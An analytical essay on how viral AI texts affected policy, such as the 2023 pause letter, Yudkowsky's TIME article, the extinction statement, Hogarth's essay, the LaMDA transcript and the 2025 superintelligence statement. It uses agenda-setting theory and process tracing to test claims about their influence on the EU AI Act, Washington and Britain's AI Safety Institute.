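# Viral Essays, Open Letters and Threads About AI, and What They Changed in Policy

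## How a widely shared text could change AI policy, and how to tell whether it did

Since 2022 a few essays, open letters and social-media threads about artificial intelligence have reached very large audiences, and commentators have credited several of them with influencing governments and AI companies. An alarm text is one whose main message is that AI poses a grave and near danger, such as the March 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A hype text is one whose main message is that AI will soon bring very large benefits or power, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. A text can be both, because an author who expects AI to become enormously powerful has grounds for hope and for fear.

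Most of these texts are about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and what might come after it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some authors expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The phrase "pacing the frontier" dates from 2026 and means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves without stopping it entirely.

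Few legislators can judge such forecasts for themselves, so they rely on researchers, companies and campaigners, which gives an outsider with a large readership a chance to influence them. Swedish newspapers offer some indirect evidence of who takes that chance. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14, people from non-governmental organisations 10, and authors with ties to both companies and universities the other four. This is a change from the 1980s and 1990s, when Swedish voters tended to follow the parties on computers and robotics. However, the count covers only one country and records who argued in print, which is only a rough guide to whom ministers consulted.

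### Four places to look for an effect

A text can affect public attention, the legislative agenda, a formal government decision or a company's conduct. These effects need not come in that order. A company can change course when no law is expected, and an official can act on an essay that the public never noticed.

Public attention is the easiest to document, using news coverage, search traffic and opinion polls from before and after publication. The relevant theory is agenda setting, which concerns influence over which issues the public and lawmakers attend to, rather than what they decide. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it in the United States in 1968 and published the result in 1972. As McCombs recounts, they asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day and compared the answers with the news. Most later comparisons have produced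 correlations of +0.50 or higher, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw concluded that news coverage strongly influences what people think about but has less influence on which side they take. An alarm text could therefore make AI a national topic without persuading anyone to support its proposed remedy.

Scholars dispute how well media coverage sets the public agenda now that audiences choose their own channels. Bennett and Iyengar argued in 2008 that such choices could leave traditional American media with minimal power over the agenda, but Shehata and Strömbäck found that Swedes still came to regard heavily covered issues as more important over time (both cited in Bruinsma and colleagues).

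Xian and colleagues, whose work the Swedish team reviews, found that English-language coverage of generative AI spiked around major technical breakthroughs and policy debates. A letter that appears during a spike will look influential even if it added nothing to the coverage.

News outlets can also cover AI heavily while giving little attention to the particular danger that an alarm text describes. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, while existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, ranked fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. This ranking fits poorly with the Swedish team's remark that much media attention since the pause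 letter had gone to long-term risks and human extinction, although the larger sample leaves out paywalled articles and those not in English. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared six countries and found that in the United States, right-leaning outlets most often covered malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones most often covered its social, economic and environmental harms.

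Attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in American domestic politics. At first, a problem worries experts but the public has not noticed it. Then dramatic events alarm people, who are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They later discover how much they would have to give up for a solution, and that many of them benefit from the present arrangement. Some lose heart, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, until the issue enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. In Downs's account, people can lose interest simply because they learn what a solution requires. This differs from alarm fatigue, in which attention or response falls after repeated warnings, and from backlash, in which a warning provokes active opposition to its authors or the policies they want.

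Downs's most useful observation for policy is that governments may create institutions and programmes while interest is high, and that these almost always persist after the public has moved on. A text that was famous for a month could in principle lead to an agency that lasts for decades. B. Guy Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that government organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. One would expect this timing if attention drives policy, but it does not show whether any one text was responsible, because many things raise concern at such a moment. Later critics have added that Downs neglected how new institutions can themselves sustain attention.

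When an issue reaches the legislative agenda, it appears in hearing notices, parliamentary questions, bills and committee reports. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) judged the evidence that news coverage shapes the policy agenda to be mixed but mostly positive. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) list several contrary results in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*. Walker found in 1977 that *The New York Times* had followed the US Senate on three safety laws instead of leading it. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders for a 1984 book and concluded that the media mostly report what government is already doing. If Kingdon was right, a burst of articles about an AI letter in the month of a hearing may reflect the hearing's effect on coverage more than the letter's effect on the hearing.

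A formal decision is a statute, an executive order, a budget or a new office. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate phase, in which officials select one idea from competing alternatives and make it public policy. Many issues reach the agenda and go no further. Kingdon explained this by arguing that three "streams" have to meet: the problems people recognise, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics. He rejected the idea of an orderly sequence in which a politician identifies a problem, the bureaucracy drafts solutions and the politician picks the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) write that attention can shift dramatically, but policy doesn't change until there are people willing and able to act.

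A policy window is a period, often fleeting according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. On this view, a viral text has the most effect when somebody has already drafted a proposal. The text may then influence when a law passes without influencing its contents, so the evidence has to include the drafting history as well as the date of signature.

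Company conduct is the hardest step to observe from outside. A delayed release, a new safety rule, a reassigned team or a dismissal counts as evidence. An executive's expression of concern is weak evidence, because the company doesn't have to change anything for the executive to say it. Internal messages and staff testimony would be better evidence than any of these, but they seldom become public except through leaks and lawsuits.

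### Telling cause from coincidence

Process tracing tests a causal claim by looking for the documents, dates and testimony that each step would leave behind. According to Mahoney, the analyst must establish that the first event happened, that the outcome happened, and that the first event caused the outcome. Claims about famous texts usually have good evidence for the first two points and very little for the third.

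*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests of the evidence for a causal claim, which differ in whether passing is necessary for accepting the claim, sufficient, both or neither.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | What it could look like for an AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (neither) | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | A minister mentions the text in a speech |
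| Hoop (necessary) | Still in contention | Eliminated | The text appeared before officials chose the measure |
| Smoking gun (sufficient) | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | A memo from the time gives the text as the reason for the measure |
| Doubly decisive (both) | Confirmed, with its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | Complete records show officials with no such plan until they read the text, and no other prompt |

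Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, since the same document can be a weak or a strong test depending on what the analyst already knows. Social scientists can also rarely rule out an explanation definitively.

One of his illustrations of the method is Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo." She argued that public horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 became a norm among American policymakers, and that this norm helps explain why the United States did not use the weapons in later crises. Before she could test that explanation against its rivals, she had to show from official documents, memoirs and biographies that the horror was real, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Anyone who credits an AI essay with a change of policy has to do the same kind of groundwork, starting with proof that the relevant officials read it.

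The rival explanations for a policy change are much the same from one AI text to the next. Product launches are the most obvious. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and a legislator who had used it could become curious or worried without reading an essay. Incidents are another. In the Netherlands, reporting on a child-benefit scandal, in which the authorities' use of algorithms had harmed families, gave politicians a specific harm to respond to. Lobbying is harder to separate from the effect of an open letter, because the organisation behind the letter may also be briefing officials in private, and the letter can get credit for a change that resulted from a meeting.

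The last rival explanation is that a proposal was already in preparation, which even careful scholars can overlook. Bruinsma and colleagues write that the European Commission "moved swiftly" to introduce AI legislation in response to the debate over risk, which they trace from ChatGPT through the pause letter. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before either existed, so the claim that the debate prompted the proposal fails a hoop test. The debate may still have changed the text before the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, but showing that would require evidence from the amendments.

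Rival explanations can also be true together. In a 2019 note to his article, Collier points to work by Sherry Zaks showing that mutually exclusive rivals are only one of several kinds. For example, a product launch may open a policy window, a lobbyist may supply the bill, and an essay may persuade a hesitant committee chair.

View counts and signature counts don't show whether a text changed policy. On the social network X, a view means roughly that a post appeared on a user's screen. The same person can generate several views, and a post that links to a long essay can collect millions from people who never open it. The total also doesn't show whether a minister's adviser saw the post. Signing a letter is a stronger act because it means taking a public position, but a signature doesn't show how closely the person read the letter or which of its sentences they believe. The number of signatures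 depends on how hard the organisers recruited. Who signed can matter more, because a few eminent researchers may impress a legislator more than ten thousand strangers would. People who already agreed with a text are the most likely to share or sign it, so both counts are poor measures of persuasion.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A small case from the months before ChatGPT shows that the steps can occur separately. On 11 June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, published *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), a long conversation with LaMDA, the company's unreleased Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Its subject is the inner life of a machine, so it is not strictly an alarm text or a hype text. Lemoine writes in the introduction that LaMDA's argument for its own sentience "at least deserves to be examined".

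The first step, public attention, is beyond doubt. News organisations in many countries covered the story, and Guterl (2022), in the *Newsweek* profile *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine*, recalled that it met with fascination, scepticism and some mockery. It is less clear how much of the attention came from Lemoine's own post, because *The Washington Post* published an article about him on the same day. Most people who heard of LaMDA probably did so through journalists and never read the transcript.

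Google's actions are also on record, though they were hardly what Lemoine wanted. CNN (2022) reported in July that Google had fired him after putting him on leave in June. According to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022), the company accused him of persistently violating employment and data security policies, including the duty to safeguard product information. That statement is close to conclusive evidence that he lost his job because of his disclosures. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the transcript he posted, because the *Post* article had reported that he was already on leave when the transcript came out. The firing also doesn't show that Google changed how it built or tested LaMDA. Its spokesperson defended the existing process, telling Engadget in *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was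 sentient* that the system had been through 11 distinct reviews.

News coverage of the LaMDA affair is not evidence that it changed the legislative agenda or formal decisions. Evidence would be a hearing, a bill or an official paper that drew on the affair. The AI Act, the largest AI law then in progress, is a poor candidate because the Commission had proposed it fourteen months earlier, and it regulates uses of AI according to the risk they pose to people, not whether a machine has feelings. Any claim that the affair influenced another measure would have to start with that measure's drafting history.

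A claim is overstated if it is stronger than the evidence available when its author made it, whether or not it later turns out to be false. Lemoine's evidence was the transcript, and it was thin. He disclosed that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. Some of the prompts also presupposed the answer. For example, Lemoine asked when LaMDA had first acquired a soul, and the program replied that the change had been gradual, over the years it had been alive. A system trained on human dialogue could produce that reply whether or not it felt anything, so the exchange is weak evidence at best.

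Google, which had a product to protect, called the claim that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded". Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whom Google had fired, had no such motive, and she also rejected the claim. In comments that Engadget quoted, she explained that systems like LaMDA model how people express intent in text and do not develop intent of their own. Although the claim was overstated, the request that somebody examine the question was reasonable.

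Later texts reached larger audiences and made far more consequential claims, but the same four questions apply to each: who read it, what followed, whether the text caused it, and whether its claims held up.

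## The March 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter is dated 22 March but first appeared publicly on 29 March. Some of the policies that people credit to the letter were already in writing by mid-March.

### What the letter asked and who signed it

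The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The pause was to include all key developers and be verifiable by outsiders. If the developers could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols ensuring that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

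The letter also asked for measures that did not depend on a pause: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A later law may therefore resemble one of these requests even though no company paused.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as the measure. It also conceded that the other reforms would take longer than six months, but argued that the pause could help "channel the political will" for them.

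The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, but the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

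At first the institute checked signatures poorly. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and others added false names. These included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying new signatories and said the names at the top of the list were genuine. By August 2026 it had counted 31,810 signatures.

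### Why the early signatories signed

The most useful evidence about what the signatures on the pause letter meant comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

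Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it unrealistic or even the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most respondents did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies and careless engineering.

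A minority of those quoted supported the pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, called a chance to step back "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel, a software researcher, would have gone further because he considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop.

Some of the others hoped to reach developers, since a public call for caution would give a nervous company an excuse to slow down. Others wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many just wanted the public to take notice.

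The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. They also collected most of the answers in April and May 2023, when it was already clear that no pause was coming, and signatories might by then have preferred to remember never expecting one. Even so, these limitations do not easily explain why some signatories said they disagreed with most of the text, so the 31,810 signatures cannot all be counted as support for a moratorium.

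### Eliezer Yudkowsky's article and the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in TIME on the day it appeared, writing that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like those at the time, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

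Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. He argued that a system that did not care about them would use the atoms in their bodies for something else, and that people would lose any conflict with it, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to a top program. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. He thought solving the problem could take 30 years or more, so a six-month pause would not help much.

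Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his plan, countries would track every graphics processor sold, since developers train AI on these chips, and would set a limit on the computing power allowed for training and lower it over time. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. When readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he replied that he meant conventional strikes on a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

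Given the evidence available in 2023, Yudkowsky overstated his claim when he described extinction as "the obvious thing that would happen". He supported it with analogies and an argument about what researchers did not know. Not knowing how to control a superintelligence is a good reason for alarm, but it does not make extinction the obvious outcome. If GPT-4 caused no deaths, that is no evidence against him either, because his prediction was about much more capable systems.

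Both texts came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March. A reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released in October 2022, already addressed the challenges the letter raised. She added that a comprehensive process was under way and that she had nothing to announce.

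The exchange shows that a warning about AI became a question for the president's spokesperson in one day. It is much weaker evidence of an effect on policy, since everything in her answer predated the letter. The laughter may have been at the idea of extinction or at the reporter's delivery, which Jean-Pierre remarked on.

### What the companies did

No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI came closest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI did not present this as a response to the letter, and it had no need to start a larger training run so soon after releasing GPT-4. Nobody outside the company could verify Altman's claim. Google presented a new model, PaLM 2, in May and said it was already training a successor, Gemini.

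Musk's conduct is harder to reconcile with his signature. The letter asked all key developers to pause, but he had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada in early March, before the letter came out, and he launched it publicly as xAI in July. Critics had suspected from the start that he wanted to slow his competitors, an idea Tegmark called "hilarious". Musk's motives, whatever they were, are weak evidence of why others signed.

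Investment also grew. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) listed events from the six months after the letter, including Amazon's announcement that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI researchers. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Little in the public record supports his guess.

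Tegmark accepted that companies were still going "full steam ahead". In a September 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, which AIPressRoom reposted, he said the letter's main goal was to make people feel safe expressing concern about AI, and that it had succeeded in that. He probably did not invent this goal after the pause failed, though it was convenient by then, because it matches what the signatories had told the MIT students in the spring.

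### The EU AI Act

The best evidence that the pause letter affected law comes from the European Parliament. On 17 April 2023, twelve members working on the EU's AI Act published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, which explicitly took note of the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected some of its "more alarmist statements" and agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules in the AI Act "specifically tailored to foundation models", meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a global summit.

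These twelve readers were well placed to change the law. They included Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two rapporteurs steering the bill through Parliament, and negotiators from several political groups. The Parliament's later draft did contain rules for foundation models, but this doesn't by itself show that the pause letter produced them.

The EU was already considering rules for general-purpose AI before the March 2023 letter. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not deal with the subject, but the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had taken it up by late 2022. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, says that just after ChatGPT launched, the Council proposed extending some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. Such texts take months to negotiate, so the work probably began before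 ChatGPT's launch too.

Then, on 14 March 2023, Tudorache and Benifei presented their own proposals, which Meyer (2023) described the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*. Providers of general-purpose AI would have to submit to external audits of performance, predictability and safety, document the risks they could not reduce, and check their training data for bias. The pause letter came out 15 days after the proposals. An early copy of the letter is also very unlikely to have inspired them, because it takes GPT-4 as its threshold and OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as the proposals.

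The core of the Parliament's definition of a foundation model also predates the letter. In March the rapporteurs defined a general-purpose system as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The Parliament's later draft separated foundation models from general-purpose systems and gave each a definition. Its definition of a foundation model, which the law firm Fieldfisher quotes in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, is almost identical to the rapporteurs' wording from March.

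The letter may still have made it politically harder to drop the rules, or persuaded the negotiators to make them stricter. Fox News reported that Tudorache thought the call for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also described it as another signal, which suggests that the letter supported a view he already held. The twelve politicians wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had prompted them to reflect on their work. They did not name the letter as their main reason for acting.

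Others were also pressing for the rules. In April the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, released a policy brief, *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, with more than 50 additional signatories. AI Now listed Timnit Gebru, one of the pause letter's fiercest critics, among the experts behind it. The Future of Life Institute had also supported work on the AI Act before the letter, so any influence it had in Brussels may have come from ordinary advocacy rather than from the letter. Only the drafts and negotiating notes from mid-March to May 2023 could separate these causes.

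The pause letter's clearest effect in Brussels was the politicians' own letter. In it, they responded to the pause letter by name, three weeks after its publication, and called for a summit, which the pause letter had not done. The pause letter influenced the agenda, and perhaps the timing, but the rules themselves originated earlier.

### Hearings and meetings in Washington

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) went further and credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That claim is overstated, because the White House blueprint and the Council's text both predate the letter, and ChatGPT had already been worldwide news for four months. The letter probably steered an existing conversation towards the most capable models and the question of whether to stop building them.

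Supporters also point to the White House's meeting with the chief executives of leading AI companies on 4 May 2023 and Altman's testimony before the Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The letter passes the hoop test here because it came before both events, but so did ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the companies' own lobbying. The administration was already asking for public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable by mid-April, when The Hindu carried the Reuters report *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023).

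Neither event led to the law Tegmark wanted. In September he complained that America still had no meaningful regulation, and he did not expect Congress to pass any that year. He was lobbying for an agency that would approve AI systems much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

### The charge of hype

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote, which supports the statement that AI can pose profound risks, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. On 31 March the four researchers credited on the paper, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply through the research institute DAIR.

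DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). It argued that the letter directed readers to imaginary "powerful digital minds", when the actual harms came from what people and corporations did with automated systems. It asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A passage that Axbom (2023) quotes also attacks the Future of Life Institute's "longtermist" outlook, which gives great weight to the distant future, and expresses dismay at how many computing professionals had signed the letter.

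This objection combines two claims that need separate answers. The first is that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and so advertised the products it was meant to stop. This was partly right. The letter states that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cites two sources, OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The institute replied that there was no known barrier to AI that matched people at almost any task, and that it might be wrong but the stakes were high if it was right. The letter's phrase rested on thin evidence from interested parties as a description of GPT-4, but it has held up well as a forecast, because the frontier models of 2026 can do far more intellectual work than GPT-4 could.

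The second claim is that focusing on distant dangers takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, added that AI did not have to reach human level to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change.

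Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. The letter also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who defended it by arguing that unlikely disasters deserve attention if they would be devastating. The institute pointed out that it had backed measures against present harms, including action by American regulators on misleading claims about AI.

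The letter does mention present harms such as propaganda and lost jobs, and its requests for auditing and liability would apply to ordinary products. Many signatories also shared the critics' priorities. Winfield, for example, was angry about the treatment of low-paid content moderators, and Vardi told the students that doomsday was not upon us and that people had to deal with the "clear and present danger". The critics had a stronger case about emphasis, since the main request concerned only models that did not yet exist. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether talk of extinction really draws concern away from present harms.

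### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The writer thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the paragraph of context that accompanied it. That paragraph notes that many leading AI companies intend to build superintelligence within a decade, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

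The 2023 letter named a model and a length of time, so anyone could see after six months that it had failed. The 2025 statement has no deadline, and its two conditions can stay unmet for decades. But it does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how much public support is enough, or when ordinary research becomes development of superintelligence. A legislature would have to settle all three before a ban could be enforced.

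This vagueness probably helped the institute recruit a wider range of people. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, alongside five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Other signatories included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; two evangelical leaders; and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Soon after the launch, *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, reported over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By August 2026 the superintelligence statement had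 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

Prominent signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said the October 2025 statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although its text uses the word "prohibition".

The institute released an opinion poll at the same time. In it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated approach. Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% result supports his point, but the poll does not support the 95% figure, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been undecided or may have wanted rapid development under better rules.

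Politicians of either American party can point to allies in the coalition, which was harder with the pause letter because its signatories were mostly technical. Researchers have also drafted an international agreement to show how a prohibition could work, so a sympathetic government would have a starting point. Neither the statement nor the draft agreement is an official act, and Rice and Mullen had both left government before they signed. The best sign of influence on lawmakers would be a bill or resolution that cited the statement or turned its two conditions into a legal test. A general bill on frontier AI would be much weaker evidence, because campaigners had been asking for one since at least 2023.

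## The 2023 extinction statement and Britain's AI safety programme

People who believe that public warnings about AI can change policy most often cite Britain. Ministers there announced an AI taskforce in March 2023, before the two relevant texts appeared. In April the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay urging AI developers to slow down, and in May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. By November the government had hosted an international summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce, which Hogarth led, into an institute for testing frontier AI.

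### Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, when the *Financial Times* published his *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). In it, he described asking a researcher at a London dinner party that February how far away AGI was. The researcher answered that it was possible "from now onwards". Other estimates, Hogarth wrote, ran from a decade to half a century or more. He was angry that a few private companies were making decisions that might affect everyone alive, without democratic oversight.

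Most of the essay is about money and incentives. Hogarth wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and that at least eight organisations had raised a combined $20 billion in 2023 to pursue AGI. Research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had far fewer resources. His 2021 survey had found fewer than 100 people working on it at the main laboratories. Alignment researchers made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and 7% at OpenAI. Many leading researchers admitted to him in private that they had no way to slow down together, and he thought they would welcome government intervention.

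He proposed a scheme called "The Island", under which experts could try to build God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, and every other attempt would be illegal. He also wanted an intergovernmental laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre, and hearings at which AI executives would testify under oath. He argued that governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips.

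"God-like" was a stronger term than his evidence or his own definition supported. He defined it as a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world. He was more careful elsewhere, writing that such a system did not yet exist and that it "could" destroy humanity, and reporting the objections of researchers who considered the whole idea hype. He expected that only a catastrophe would make governments take the danger seriously, but this proved wrong within ten weeks, when the British government gave him a job.

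The essay spread well beyond the newspaper's subscribers. In *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, Longreads recommended it on 14 April 2023 as insightful "but also terrifying", and TIME later called it viral in its profile *Ian Hogarth*.

### Why the statement was one sentence long

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

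The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted people to be able to sign even if they disagreed about which dangers were most serious or what to do about them. He told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). Some signatories of the earlier pause letter had objected to most of its contents. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), added that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to make this easier. But because the statement asked for nothing specific, a government could agree with it without committing to any particular action.

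More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leader from Meta signed. The centre checked each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter. The executives' names mattered most, because few laboratory leaders had signed that letter in March and these signatories were building the technology they warned about.

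The sentence itself gives no probability or date, so it is hard to call it overstated. It only ranks a risk by how much attention it deserves. The press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", and its text described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many experts are worried, but not how large the danger is. Journalists also turned the comparison of priorities into a comparison of risks, as in the radio station LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023).

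### What was already under way

| Date in 2023 | Step | State of things beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| March | Ministers announce a taskforce on foundation models | Earlier than both texts |
| 24 April | Ministers give it £100 million | The taskforce existed on paper; the essay was less than two weeks old |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discusses "existential threats" with three AI chief executives | Six days before the statement's release |
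| June | Sunak announces a summit and appoints Hogarth | The government had promised in April to name a chair; it may have planned the summit by May |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the statement | The EU was already negotiating the AI Act |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement and announces an AI Safety Institute | The taskforce had been hiring researchers for months |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | In preparation since the summer |

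The taskforce began as nearly the opposite of what Hogarth wanted. In the press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, UK ministers promised to accelerate Britain's "sovereign" capability in foundation models and spread them through public services, with the first pilots within six months. They also spoke of making Britain a standard bearer for AI safety, mostly to win public trust so that people would adopt the technology. The essay therefore did not create the taskforce, and it is unlikely to have produced the funding.

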